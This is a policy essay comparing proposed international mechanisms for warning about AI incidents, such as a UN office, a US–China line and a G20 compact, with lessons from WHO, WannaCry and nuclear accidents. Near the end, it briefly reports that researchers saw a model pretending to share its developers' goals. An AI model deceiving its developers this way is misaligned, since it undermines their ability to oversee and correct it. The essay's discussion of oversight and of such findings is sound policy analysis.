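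Cormann's version of the centre would coordinate alerts between governments and AI laboratories, and companies that reported in good faith would face no legal or commercial penalty. This would help with the reluctance to report described earlier, but the OECD could not grant legal protection itself, so each member would have to change its own law. The OECD has some experience of collecting information from developers. By the time of the summit, 25 organisations in nine countries had sent it detailed reports on how they managed AI risks, under a voluntary code that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. But companies write those reports without time pressure, so they are weak evidence of whether the same firms would immediately report an emergency such as the theft of model weights.

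Cormann described a possibility, and nobody at the session committed money, staff or a date. Another difficulty is that China is not a member of the OECD. The OECD could invite non-members among the fifty countries that follow its AI principles, but a centre without China would have no direct route to Chinese developers. If a Chinese model with published weights were used in the hospital attack, the centre could warn its members but might struggle to find anyone who could explain how the model's safeguards had failed.

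Ministers from smaller countries made the best case for a shared centre. Singapore's Josephine Teo said her country relies on AI developed elsewhere and does not always set the rules. She drew a comparison with the distance that air traffic controllers leave behind an Airbus A380, whose engine blast can endanger the next aircraft. Airlines would struggle if every airport had a different rule, and airports can agree on a safe distance only after long testing. Alert levels for AI have the same problem, because a hospital supplier that sells in twenty countries cannot easily follow twenty sets of emergency instructions.

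Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo added that standards achieve little without an agency that can enforce them. Malaysia had promoted an AI safety network within ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Few small countries can afford to keep AI specialists on duty around the clock, so regional networks like this could give them a shared contact point for warnings. The network will first need trained staff and money, and Donahoe asked what would make it more than an aspiration.

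### Safety institutes and the Manchester Compact

The AI safety institutes already have much of the technical knowledge that a response centre would need. The American government launched an international network of them in San Francisco in November 2024, and the World Internet Conference notes that members have since tested AI agents together. China was not a founding member. Joint testing helps prepare for a crisis, because engineers who have compared results on the same model will understand one another quickly. Running a warning system is different, though, because a testing team can schedule its work and its members have no general duty to warn the rest of the world.

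The institutes also depend on the companies for access to models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, one of the strongest in the network. If a company can withhold a model before release, it could also decline to share its logs during an emergency. The network would need members with legal powers, or a firm link to regulators who have them, as the experts in Athens suggested.

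Britain is seeking a political agreement that would cover some of this. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, first proposed a global AI agreement in September 2026 and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He gave more detail on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), calling for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 group of large economies, over which Britain presides in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: humans can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how companies manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

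Incident reporting is part of one guardrail, but Burnham's announcement does not define "quick" with a deadline or list the incidents to be reported. It also leaves open whether a developer would report to its own government, to Britain's institute or to an international desk. Burnham's domestic plans include a cybersecurity bill that would require operators of essential services, such as health and energy, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In the hospital example, British hospitals would have to report their failures within a day, but the bill is aimed at essential services and their IT suppliers, not at the AI developer that had noticed the odd accounts. A Compact with a similar deadline for developers would require that developer to report too.

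No country has yet agreed to the Compact. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. That order is risky because Britain will have neither if the talks fail, and in the meantime it will be asking other countries to impose duties that its own developers do not have.

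The G20 is nevertheless an attractive place to try, because it includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. Its members could agree on the political principle that developers must report. But it has no permanent secretariat and its presidency changes every year, so another organisation would have to receive the warnings. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" that must overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule. If American reservations prove too strong, Burnham could go ahead with a smaller group, but the Compact would then lose the main advantage of the G20.

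### When a major power leaves

Relying on a central body carries the risk that a major member will leave or reject its rules, as recently happened in global health. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States, a founding member of WHO and its largest funder, to leave the organization. He objected to WHO's handling of COVID-19, other governments' influence over it and the size of the American contribution. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025, Marco Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. Under the IHR's opt-out procedure, they only had to give notice.

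WHO lost money and expertise when the United States left, but its warnings still reached other countries during the Ebola outbreak four months later. Membership did not guarantee compliance, since Canada, which is still a member, ignored WHO's advice on travel bans, as the United States did.

An AI body would be much more vulnerable than WHO to a US withdrawal. The United States does not control the evidence about an outbreak in the DRC, so WHO could investigate without it. But American companies develop many of the leading AI models, and only the American government can readily compel them to hand over logs. If the United States left a UN platform for AI, the platform could still collect reports of failing hospitals but might never learn what the attackers had asked the model to do. China's departure would similarly limit what the platform could learn about Chinese models.

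The World Internet Conference complains that some major countries can dominate international agendas or withdraw from them. It suggests continuously and publicly assessing how well each country takes part, so that leaving would harm a country's reputation. This would probably do little to deter a government that announces its departure proudly. Making membership useful is more promising. For example, the body could send the basic warning to everyone but share technical details only with states that supply them.

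The American withdrawal is weaker evidence for a bilateral line than it may first appear, because when one of 193 countries leaves a universal body, the other 192 can still warn one another. A bilateral line is easier to create, but it fails if either country stops answering, as China has done several times.

### Broad membership or speed

The candidates have nearly opposite strengths. This is how they compare in early December 2026:

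| Candidate | Membership | Access to technical evidence | Speed | Political acceptability | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN platform | Potentially all 193 UN members | Only what governments pass on | Slow, unless a duty officer can act alone | High in many smaller states; doubtful in Washington | No emergency role |
| US–China line | Two countries | Good, through agencies that work with developers | Potentially within hours | Both presidents support it, but disputes could silence it | To establish a channel and a dialogue |
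| OECD response centre | Mostly wealthy countries, without China | Voluntary reports from companies | Unknown | Good among members | Nothing; Cormann raised it as a possibility |
| Network of safety institutes | A limited group of governments | Strong expertise, but access depends on companies | Built for testing, not alarms | Good for technical work | Joint testing |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they accept it | Developers would report incidents | No deadline yet | Uncertain in Washington and Beijing | Nothing yet |

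Speed and broad membership conflict less than they appear to in the table, because they matter most at different times. The hardest work in the first hours is technical and needs only a few parties. In the hospital attack, the American developer would tell its government about the odd accounts, and officials would ask Beijing whether Chinese companies had seen the same code. The response at this stage should not wait for 193 governments to agree.

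Bilateral lines are bad for telling all other countries which software to disconnect. Linking every pair of the 193 UN members would take 18,528 lines, while linking each member to one central office would take only 193. The office would have to confirm that the message was genuine and pass it on to a contact in each country, but it would not need to understand how the attack worked.

The most workable arrangement is therefore probably a fast channel between the leading AI powers, linked to a UN office that forwards warnings to all countries. Karson and Koh's proposal allows for this, since they want their channel to be able to admit more countries later. The office could start with a list of contacts and a few people on duty, without waiting for the conventions the World Internet Conference envisions. It should also accept reports from any country, so that a ministry in Malawi could report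 failing hospitals without first finding a contact in the US government.

The weak point would be the connection between the two. Officials in Washington and Beijing might agree that a flaw was dangerous and still keep it quiet, to exploit it or to spare a national company embarrassment. The two governments could agree that a warning goes to the UN office automatically after a few hours unless both object, so that either could release it even if the other wanted to wait. This would not help if both preferred silence, so the OECD, the safety institutes and private researchers would still need their own ways to alert the office.

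## Agreements drafted before a crisis

Washington and Beijing would have to accept an automatic rule for releasing warnings before either had anything to hide. Governments seldom bind themselves like this while a danger is still hypothetical. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way around this. It argues that rivalry makes binding AI agreements almost impossible today, but that a serious crisis could briefly change this. The outcome would then depend largely on what governments had prepared.

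They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its models' weights and training methods. Many smaller countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Public funding for oversight is also tiny compared with industry spending. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, while one industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone.

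Six months after the paper came out, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to open an AI incident line, although no AI disaster had forced them to. This weakens the argument only slightly, because neither government accepted a binding obligation and Wilkinson and colleagues had allowed for limited cooperation in narrow areas.

In a crisis, leaders can see the harm that inaction causes, and the groups that normally block agreements are less able to do so. But political attention soon fades. If it lasts a year, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate will come too late, while one that needs only a final round of bargaining might succeed.

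### What governments would prepare

The paper mainly proposes that states draft "off-the-shelf" treaties now and adopt them when a crisis makes that possible. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A full US-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported the idea, so they could agree relatively quickly once they did. The example shows that drafts can be useful when politics change, but no sudden disaster preceded the amendment, so it is weak evidence of how a draft would fare in a crisis.

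A usable draft would have a fixed core that sets out its scope, main duties, shared definitions and an outline of enforcement. Separate modules would cover particular sectors and kinds of harm, and governments could choose those that fitted the crisis. Existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. States could postpone the most divisive questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each gives up, until adoption. This makes drafting easier but may leave the main disagreements unresolved.

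Private researchers have already written one such text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete model treaty, with commentary and a plan for introducing it in stages. The treaty would delay the development of AI far more capable than humans until developers could build it safely. The researchers do not expect states to adopt it soon and offer it as a long-term goal. The text could save government lawyers some drafting work, but diplomats would still have to negotiate most of the terms because no government backs it.

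Pre-agreed red lines would determine when the prepared measures applied. For example, using AI to design a biological weapon would activate a procedure for reporting the threat. Red lines could also trigger something like the Venice group's proposed global contingency plan, although somebody would still have to judge whether an event had crossed one.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. The institutes' international network would host rapid-response teams of engineers, similar to the medical teams that WHO brings together during outbreaks. This is the paper's clearest borrowing from global health, and it copies an activity of WHO's rather than one of its rules. The first teams would come from allied countries because these already trust one another, which would leave China out. National laws would specify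 which conditions activate emergency powers, such as demanding a company's data or temporarily restricting a service, and courts would limit their use.

Developers would build in circuit breakers, which The Future Society also recommends, and kill switches that shut down or pause a whole system. A circuit breaker might trip when a model started to solve a technical problem that was holding up a chemical attack. Governments would also invest in forensic methods for finding the cause of an incident and in chips that report how they are used. Until governments can demand access to private systems, outsiders could look for unusual behaviour through a model's public interface, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a bank.

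Finally, experts and diplomats would need to know whom to call. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend confidential lines between governments, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and direct contacts between technical specialists, as in cybersecurity. Countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could host talks on neutral ground. Officials would also practise explaining a crisis to the public, and allied governments would investigate together so they could agree on who or what had caused it.

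In the imagined hospital attack, these measures would help at different times. A circuit breaker might block the attackers' requests within minutes. Engineers from the institutes could spend the next day comparing the attack code with the damaged systems. The draft treaty would become useful weeks later, when governments were discussing how to prevent another attack and could adopt, for example, a module requiring developers to report suspicious code within hours. Wilkinson and colleagues sometimes don't distinguish between these timescales when they argue that ready-made agreements would let states act quickly in an emergency, since an unsigned draft gives officials no new powers on the first day.

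### Lessons from finance and WannaCry

Wilkinson and colleagues studied three earlier crises, using published research and interviews. Their most successful case is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets. Banks in all the major economies were in trouble at about the same time, so their governments had similar reasons to act. Experts understood how failures spread from one bank to the next, and central banks and finance ministries could use emergency powers. Afterwards, the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, the Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body, and regulators agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

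The second case closely resembles the hospital attack. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

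Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. They also credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals. But by their own account, UN experts had developed the relevant norms as early as 2015, so the attack at most strengthened an existing norm.

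They use these two cases and COVID-19 to identify four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting rules. Governments must see the event as a shared threat, someone must hold accepted authority to act, procedures must already exist for turning decisions into action, and the main players must still want the reforms once the panic is over. Lasting rules are most likely after a crisis that has an undeniable cause and hurts all major powers about equally, in a field with trusted experts and working institutions.

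Many AI crises would not fit that description. After the hospital attack, investigators might argue for weeks about how much the model had contributed. If the developer was American and the attackers were Chinese, each government could blame the other. A failure at an AI provider that froze payments on several continents would fit better, because financial regulators already work together and every large economy would lose money.

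### Why the IHR were not enough for COVID-19

COVID-19 was large and urgent enough that it should have produced cooperation, and states already had the International Health Regulations. But after WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January 2020, governments chose separate responses. China imposed strict quarantines and mass screening, Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. The official death toll exceeds 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of between 19.2 and 36.3 million excess deaths.

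They give three main reasons for the failure. People could not agree on basic facts, because the origin of the virus was in dispute, expertise had become a political issue and false information was widespread. WHO was already weak and could not enforce its advice. Governments put their own populations first, especially when buying vaccines.

Wilkinson and colleagues summarise the second reason as "no institutional foundations to empower", which is too strong. WHO had legally binding rules, a contact point in almost every country and more than a decade of experience with the present IHR. These foundations covered warnings much better than the response. The IHR had no system for sharing out scarce vaccines, for example. Most AI proposals also concentrate on warnings. An AI body created tomorrow would start with less authority and experience than WHO had in 2020.

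Scientists cooperated more successfully than governments did. They quickly shared genetic data on the virus and developed vaccines through international partnerships while American and Chinese politicians argued over its origin. This is some evidence for the expert channels that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, though sharing a genetic sequence is easier than giving a rival the details of a powerful AI model.

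### From SARS to the Pandemic Agreement

The argument can be tested more closely in health law, because SARS and COVID-19 affected the same institution 17 years apart. WHO's members had asked for a revision of the old rules in 1995, eight years before SARS made it urgent. Countries contained that outbreak within about four months, and WHO's members adopted the present IHR in May 2005, just over two years after the global alert. This fits the Chatham House thesis well, because the revision was already under way, WHO could host the negotiations, and SARS had exposed an obvious gap in the old rules.

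Agreement took much longer after COVID-19. States decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared the PHEIC. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but states cannot yet put it into practice because they postponed one of its most contentious parts, the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under this annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

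Negotiators have been working on the annex since July 2025. They missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories that WHO would coordinate. They differ on where to keep samples and data, on what terms to share them, and when a company must start giving something back. According to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), the African plan would leave samples and data with countries or regions and require manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO to get access.

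The sense of urgency has faded. In September, one architect of the pandemic agreement expressed concern about delays (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026), but some delegations at that month's talks saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The United States objected to a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness, partly because it referred to the unfinished annex (Fletcher, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, 2026). The General Assembly had hoped for consensus but had to vote on 12 October. The declaration passed by 153 to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026).

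The latest round of talks ended on 13 November, again without a finished annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. Even if negotiators meet it, more than seven years will have passed since WHO declared the emergency.

This record supports the claim that the chance for agreement is brief, but it is also evidence against postponing the hardest questions. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement took much the same approach that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for AI when they settled the core text and left a dispute over benefits and burdens for later. That dispute now keeps the whole agreement from working. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves criticise the agreement because its guidance on vaccine access and funding is missing or non-binding.

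An AI treaty would involve a similar exchange. A country without AI companies might report an attack on its hospitals and expect a software fix or access to defensive AI tools in return. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region in the November talks, said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." A draft AI agreement should therefore state what a country gets for an early report, starting with software fixes, which are easy to share.

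### When other disasters led to agreements

Nuclear and environmental history also suggests that preparation matters, though it does not guarantee a treaty.

| Event | What existed beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but almost no harm outside the plant | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A UN framework and industrial substitutes for the harmful gases | The binding Montreal Protocol, two years later |
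| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | The IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | WHO and a revision already under way | The present IHR, about two years later |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | The IAEA and the Chernobyl conventions | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO and the IHR | The Pandemic Agreement, still unfinished |

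Chernobyl led to agreement fastest. Radioactive fallout crossed many borders, instruments at a Swedish power plant detected it before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, and its source was soon beyond doubt. The IAEA had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and governments on both sides of the Cold War accepted it as a host for negotiations. AI has no equivalent institution, and few AI incidents would leave such clear evidence.

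Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was better prepared by then, yet no new treaty followed. One likely reason is that the conventions on warning and assistance already existed, so there was a less obvious gap for a new treaty to fill. A severe accident and a capable institution are therefore not enough to produce a treaty. There must also be a specific problem that a treaty can solve.

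Three Mile Island is a more encouraging precedent for AI because a limited accident led to useful institutions. The American nuclear industry responded by founding an organisation to set standards and inspect plants. After Chernobyl, that organisation became the model for a worldwide association in which plant operators review one another's safety. AI companies could start reviewing one another's emergency plans after a smaller incident, without waiting for a treaty.

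### The case against counting on a crisis

People easily forget the shocks that changed nothing, so a handful of famous cases cannot show how often crises lead to cooperation. Some shocks also make rivalry worse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch alarmed Americans and set off the space race. A disaster involving a Chinese model could likewise persuade Washington to build its own systems faster.

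Wilkinson and colleagues partly answer this objection. They deliberately choose crises with different outcomes, add climate change as another failure, and acknowledge that a crisis guarantees neither progress nor good rules. But with three cases and four factors, they cannot tell which factors determined the outcomes. A stronger study would start with every serious failure in a few industries over several decades and count how many led to an agreement.

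The first AI crisis could also be too severe, or too hard to interpret, to learn from. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* assesses several possible disasters, partly by asking whether each would come early enough, whether people would blame AI and whether they would then want to restrain it. A pandemic created with AI help might exhaust governments while AI development continued. Investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and the public might want more AI because it helped to develop the vaccine. A mild event, by contrast, can have too little impact to serve as a warning. In 2015, a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community.

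The Chatham House paper does not fully address the possibility that a crisis could leave governments unable to act. Its best answer is technical measures such as circuit breakers and shutdown procedures, which could limit the damage and give states more time. Unlike a treaty, which can be adopted after a crisis, these measures would have to work during the first one.

Experts may also disagree about whether a warning has occurred. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, AI safety researchers once agreed that seeing a model pretend to share its developers' goals would be a reason to stop development. When researchers later reported a model doing this, experts disagreed about what it meant. A reader's comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Pre-agreed red lines would help because experts would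 have to decide what a result meant before they knew which company or country it would embarrass.

Politicians could also use the theory as an excuse to do nothing until disaster strikes. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* rejects waiting because a suitable warning may never come. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to begin preparing now. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer states to agree before anyone is hurt. Still, a government that opposes regulation could use their claim that coordination is "close to impossible" to justify inaction. The deadlock does not justify it, because much of what they recommend, including exercises and crisis duties for national safety institutes, requires no agreement between Washington and Beijing.
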